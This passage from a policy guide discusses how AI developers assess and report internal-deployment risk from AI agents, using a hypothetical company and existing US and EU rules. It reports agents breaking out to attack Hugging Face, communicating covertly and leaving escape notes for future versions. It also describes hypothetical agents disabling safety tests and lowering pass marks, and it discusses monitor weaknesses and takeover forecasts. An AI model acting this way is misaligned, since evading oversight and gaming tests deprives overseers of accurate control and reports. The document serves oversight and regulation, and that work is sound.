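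OpenAI regards the incident as an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. That is a fair objection to treating 700 attackers as typical, but the circumstances may be less unusual than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI acknowledges that faults in large training runs make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved, and the first known case, in May, began with an ordinary spreadsheet exercise whose files the agent couldn't reach. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, OpenAI's agents also used more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed breaches by their own agents.

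Cotra takes a much darker view. She feels that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that agents will probably be able to establish a covert and lasting rogue deployment within six months, and that another jump of this size could motivate them to try. This is her personal judgement, based on comparing two points, not on a measured trend. One reader of her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that a system trying very hard to complete a task finds it useful to communicate, hide information and influence whoever is marking the work.

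On either view, an assessor would have expected agents to misbehave when their tasks were blocked. The views differ over whether agents would also misbehave when nothing was blocking them, and whether they would hide it from people as well as from a scorer. Wijk and colleagues could not settle this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Outside the test, an OpenAI model in internal use reportedly left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could get free of the company's constraints, according to a Reuters report cited by Transformer. That looks more like a plan that outlasts a task, although the notes alone don't show what the model was trying to achieve.

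Calder could test the difference on its own model. It could give one group of agents a task they can solve, a second group an impossible version, and a third the impossible version with a way to report failure. If 1 per cent of the first group broke the rules, compared with 20 per cent of the second and 2 per cent of the third, most of the rule-breaking would come from impossible tasks, and Calder could reduce it by letting agents report failure. If the third group's rate were also 20 per cent, letting agents report failure would not be enough, and Calder would need to find out what else was driving the behaviour before giving the agents more access.

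## Reporting the assessment and keeping it current

Calder's assessor now has to write up the findings for the company's leaders, and some governments want to see them too. California, New York and the EU all have rules that relate to the internal use of AI models, but they let developers decide most of what a report contains.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that train a model above the law's computing threshold and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. New York's RAISE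 Act has much the same text and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these laws with the EU's rules. It was written before New York settled the final wording of its law, so Calder should check the middle column against the statute.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
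|---|---|---|---|
| Binds | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies that sign it |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Routine report on internal use | Quarterly summary | Quarterly summary | No fixed interval; updates after material changes |
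| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| Developers must register | No | Yes, every two years | No |

In both states the deadline shrinks to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state laws have several gaps. Both require a company to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word, so Calder could claim that its 100 agents are still an experiment. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the published plan. A company only has to do what its plan promises, which may be little. SB 53 also treats a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a spy could steal Calder's weights without triggering the 15-day reporting deadline.

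No one is required to check the summaries, and regulators do not receive the evaluation data or incident logs behind them. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for verifying what a company writes. New York's register will list developers but not the models they run internally. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

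Audits, which Illinois' SB 315 covers, could help here. Calder should check whether SB 315 applies to the company, and from what date, before planning around it. An audit is most useful if the auditor can see the underlying data and test the safeguards, since an auditor who reads only the summary will know little more than the regulator does.

### The EU code and internal models

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by signing the code of practice, and those that don't sign must satisfy the AI Act in some other way. The code's requirement to guard against insiders, including models, is more explicit than anything Kwon and Casper describe in the American laws. Signatories must also describe their security measures to the European AI Office and report how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

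It is less clear whether the rules cover a model that never leaves the company. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question but argues that the act can reasonably be read to cover such a model. The act applies to companies that put AI systems into service, which it defines as supplying a system for first use by a customer or "for own use in the Union". It does not define "supply", but other EU product rules use the word to mean making something available. The definition of an AI system does not depend on whether its users are inside or outside the company. So if Calder gives its internal agents to engineers in a Dublin office, it has arguably put them into service.

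The first exception covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and the second covers research and testing before a system goes into service. A developer might claim that agents which write training code are doing scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this claim should fail because the research serves a commercial product.

Even if the act applies, the AI Office may learn little. The code requires a detailed report on a model when a company places it on the market. For purely internal models, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes. But a recital in the act's explanatory preamble treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On that reading, Calder would also owe the detailed report for its agents. Until someone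 tests that reading, Calder would be wise to prepare one.

### Federal documents

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is cited in the Alfozan prosecution, on 5 June 2026. It is addressed to officials such as the directors of national intelligence and the FBI, so it does not appear to create duties for AI developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as an instruction to national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, the FBI and the intelligence director's office must build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. *Speed over Caution*, a commentary on the memorandum, lists partnerships on threat intelligence, joint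 testing, vetting of personnel and data-centre security.

These tasks are for agencies and do not oblige Calder to report anything about its insiders, but they could still help the company. For example, an intelligence agency may know that a job applicant works for a foreign state, which Calder would be unlikely to discover on its own. Before accepting such help, a company should settle what the agency may do with information about its staff.

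More practical guidance came on 16 October, when three federal bodies, including CISA, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. The takeover of OpenAI's shared software store in June was probably a control incident under this definition. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. The guidance advises companies to assess the risks before they start or resume a training run or test, and to go ahead only when their leaders are satisfied.

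The definition leaves out actions caused by an outsider's hidden instructions to an agent or by a deliberately planted flaw. Calder should record those too, because investigators often cannot tell at first who or what prompted an agent to act.

### When to send a new report

Delaney and colleagues propose a procedure that is more demanding than the state laws. The developer asks up to three questions about an internal system:

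1. Does it pose a higher risk than any system the developer has released?
2. Has the previous safety case stopped holding, in whole or in part?
3. Have three months passed since the last report?

If the system poses no higher risk, the developer only has to meet its legal duties. If it does, and no safety case exists yet, the developer has to write one. It has to replace an existing case when the risk from means, motive or opportunity has increased, or after a significant incident that nobody foresaw. The developer then has 14 days to send a comprehensive update, or a shorter one on the affected parts if the rest of the argument still holds. The quarterly report is there to catch small changes that add up.

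The amount of work in each update should depend on how much has changed. A large jump in capability calls for new uplift trials and new test attacks on the safeguards. If little has changed in a quarter, the developer can repeat its earlier argument, update the headcounts and incident figures, and cite old trials that are still valid.

The 14-day deadline limits how long the regulator waits for a report, but a risky system can run in the meantime. Four days after OpenAI resumed testing, its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a report that met the deadline could have arrived ten days after the attack began. Calder should finish its own assessment before making a change and use the 14 days only to complete the paperwork.

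### One change at Calder

Calder sent its last full report on 1 February. On 10 March, it plans to give its 50 coding agents write access to the system that runs its safety tests so they can repair broken tests.

Calder sells the same model to customers, so the agents are in scope only because of their unusual access, the criterion that Delaney and colleagues leave out. The permission will let the agents alter the evidence that Calder uses to judge its models, but Calder could still describe it as one new tool, which Delaney and colleagues treat as a minor change.

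The assessor then goes through the safety case. The agents' means and motive have not changed, but an old finding about motive now matters much more. The model disabled a safety test in 30 of 100 runs where the test blocked its job. The agents' opportunity has grown. Calder had argued that they could not sabotage the safety tests because they could not edit them, and that argument fails on 10 March. The argument about copying weights still holds if the test system sits behind the same limit on outgoing data. Calder must therefore issue a partial update by 24 March.

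A good update would include a new trial. In a copy of the new system, Calder could give the agents 100 jobs that a safety test blocks and count how often they edit the test. If they edit it 25 times, Calder should let them propose repairs and have a person review and apply them. The agents would have no direct write access, and the old argument would still hold if the reviewers are careful.

SB 53 would require much less. Under the law, each company sets its own criteria for when a change to a model is large enough to disclose. If Calder's criteria do not mention permissions, the state might not hear about the new access until the next quarterly summary, on 1 May, and perhaps only in one line.

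Suppose Calder grants the access anyway and finds on 2 April that an agent has lowered a pass mark so that its own code would pass. The company should withdraw the access that day and send a comprehensive update by 16 April. Arguing that the procedure applies only to unforeseen incidents, and that Calder's trial had predicted this one, would be a poor defence because it would mean Calder had known about the danger and accepted it.

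The due date of the next quarterly report is also unclear. It is 1 May if the quarter runs from the February report, but Calder could wait until 24 June if the March update counts as a report. The quarter should run from the last full report, because otherwise frequent small updates could keep postponing a review of everything they don't cover.

Small changes can add up to a large increase in risk, so after each new permission the assessor should compare the system with its state at the last full assessment, not with its state the week before. If Calder gives its agents one more permission every week, and each makes successful sabotage 5 per cent more likely, no single week's change would look important, but the chance of successful sabotage after 12 weeks would be about 80 per cent higher (1.05^12 ≈ 1.8).

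### The confidential annex

Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers put their findings on staff insiders in a separate annex that only regulators see. The annex would describe the vetting process, access rules and monitoring, and give the results of attacks on the safeguards. A malicious employee could use these details to choose the least guarded route. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of security tests.

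Some of this information is more dangerous to publish than the rest. If Calder publishes that 20 people can copy its weights, a foreign intelligence service learns that the group is small, but not who is in it. Disclosing that nobody monitors one of its backup servers would be more dangerous, because a thief would then know where to go. The company could reasonably publish its headcounts, the dates of its tests and whether an outside team carried them out, and keep names, locations and known weaknesses in the annex.

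Delaney and colleagues consider the findings on AI systems more suitable for a public summary. I expect much of the same caution to apply to them, since a description of what a monitor misses is useful to a misaligned model too, and future models may well learn from whatever is online. Delaney and colleagues do ask developers to consider this when deciding what to redact. Calder should describe the weaknesses of its monitors in a confidential annex, whether the monitors watch people or agents, and should not let its agents read or draft that annex.

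A drawback of secrecy is that only the regulator can find mistakes in an annex, whereas researchers, journalists and rival companies can find them in a public report. Delaney and colleagues accept that reporting is worth little unless regulators can assess what they receive. If ten developers each send an annex every quarter and each annex takes a week to read, a regulator needs only 40 weeks of work a year, or roughly one full-time reader. It may be harder to find somebody who understands both AI systems and insider threats well enough to notice, for example, that a detection rate comes from a test of last year's monitor.

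Employees could correct a false annex, but the law gives them limited help. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires the company to update them monthly on its investigation of what they report. An engineer in another department who knows that the approval rule is a formality may not qualify for this protection. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

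Outside auditors can partly solve this problem, because they can read material the public cannot and then publish their conclusions. METR did this when it reviewed an unredacted version of an Anthropic report. The federal government is considering something similar. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to check, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Reporting to the board matters especially for insider threats, since the annex may concern the chief executive. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace one it dislikes, so the government would have to actually carry out its own checks.

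### What developers published in 2026

For AI systems, the proposal is close to what the most open developers already do. Delaney and colleagues based many of their recommendations on published assessments, especially Anthropic's. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described how it deliberately trained misaligned models, including overt saboteurs, to see whether its monitoring would catch them. Its August report was similarly specific about the limits of that monitoring.

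For staff, the proposal goes further than current practice, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic candidly admitted that it could not yet defend against sophisticated insiders, but a regulator would also want to know how many people have each kind of access and how the safeguards performed when attacked.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes the warning signs in detail, but the company published it six weeks after the attack. The proposed procedure might have revealed them sooner. If the company had treated its agents' unauthorised access to the internet on 26 May as a significant incident, it would have had to produce a new safety case by about 9 June, a month before the attack. Writing it would have forced somebody to explain why the company could still rely on isolation. The procedure's weakness is that the deadline starts only when somebody decides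 that an incident is significant.

### Signs of a weak report

Readers who cannot inspect Calder's systems can still learn a lot from how the company argues. The table compares sentences from a poor draft with better versions.

| Poor draft | What is missing | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| "Our monitoring detects unauthorised copying of the weights." | A test result | "Staff noticed 16 of 20 unannounced test copies. The true rate could be as low as 56 per cent." |
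| "We found no sign that the model would sabotage our research." | The best counterargument | "Our tests miss 40 per cent of the hidden tendencies we plant, so one could remain." |
| No mention of an uplift trial | A reason for the omission | "We did not repeat the trial because neither our model nor the best public one has changed since the last." |

Claims about safeguards are the easiest to check. Readers look for what the testers tried, how often they succeeded and when. Calder, for example, requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, and its evidence that this rule works is that approvers refused nine of the ten bad requests its security team planted. Without that result, readers would know only that the rule exists. Delaney and colleagues also want a technical annex with the prompts, tools and scoring rules behind each test, so that others can repeat the tests.

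Missing counterarguments are harder to spot, since the reader has to think of them. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to present the strongest case against their own conclusions, as engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries often do. A reader can check for gaps by giving the report to a sceptical colleague for an hour. If the colleague's best objection isn't in the report, the company either failed to think of it or left it out. Some reports answer only weak objections, such as that no test is perfect. A useful counterargument is specific enough that a result could confirm it.

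A report doesn't have to contain every kind of evidence, but it should explain what it omits, because readers can't otherwise tell a deliberate choice from an oversight. Readers can use the recommended list to mark what is missing without a reason, though comparing the report with the previous one is often quicker. If Calder gave the number of people with helpful-only access in February and left it out in May, the number may have risen.

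Old test results can mislead in the same way. Calder may reuse a trial that remains valid, but a test of how well agents evade its monitors provides little evidence once the company has upgraded the model. Each result should therefore include its date and the versions of the model and safeguard used.

Regulators should be careful not to discourage candid reports. The better versions in the table make Calder look less safe than the poor draft does, although they all describe the same company. If a regulator penalises Calder for disclosing a detection rate of 80 per cent and accepts a rival's unsupported claim that its monitoring works, both companies will learn to leave the number out. The regulator should ask for the rival's test results before judging either company.
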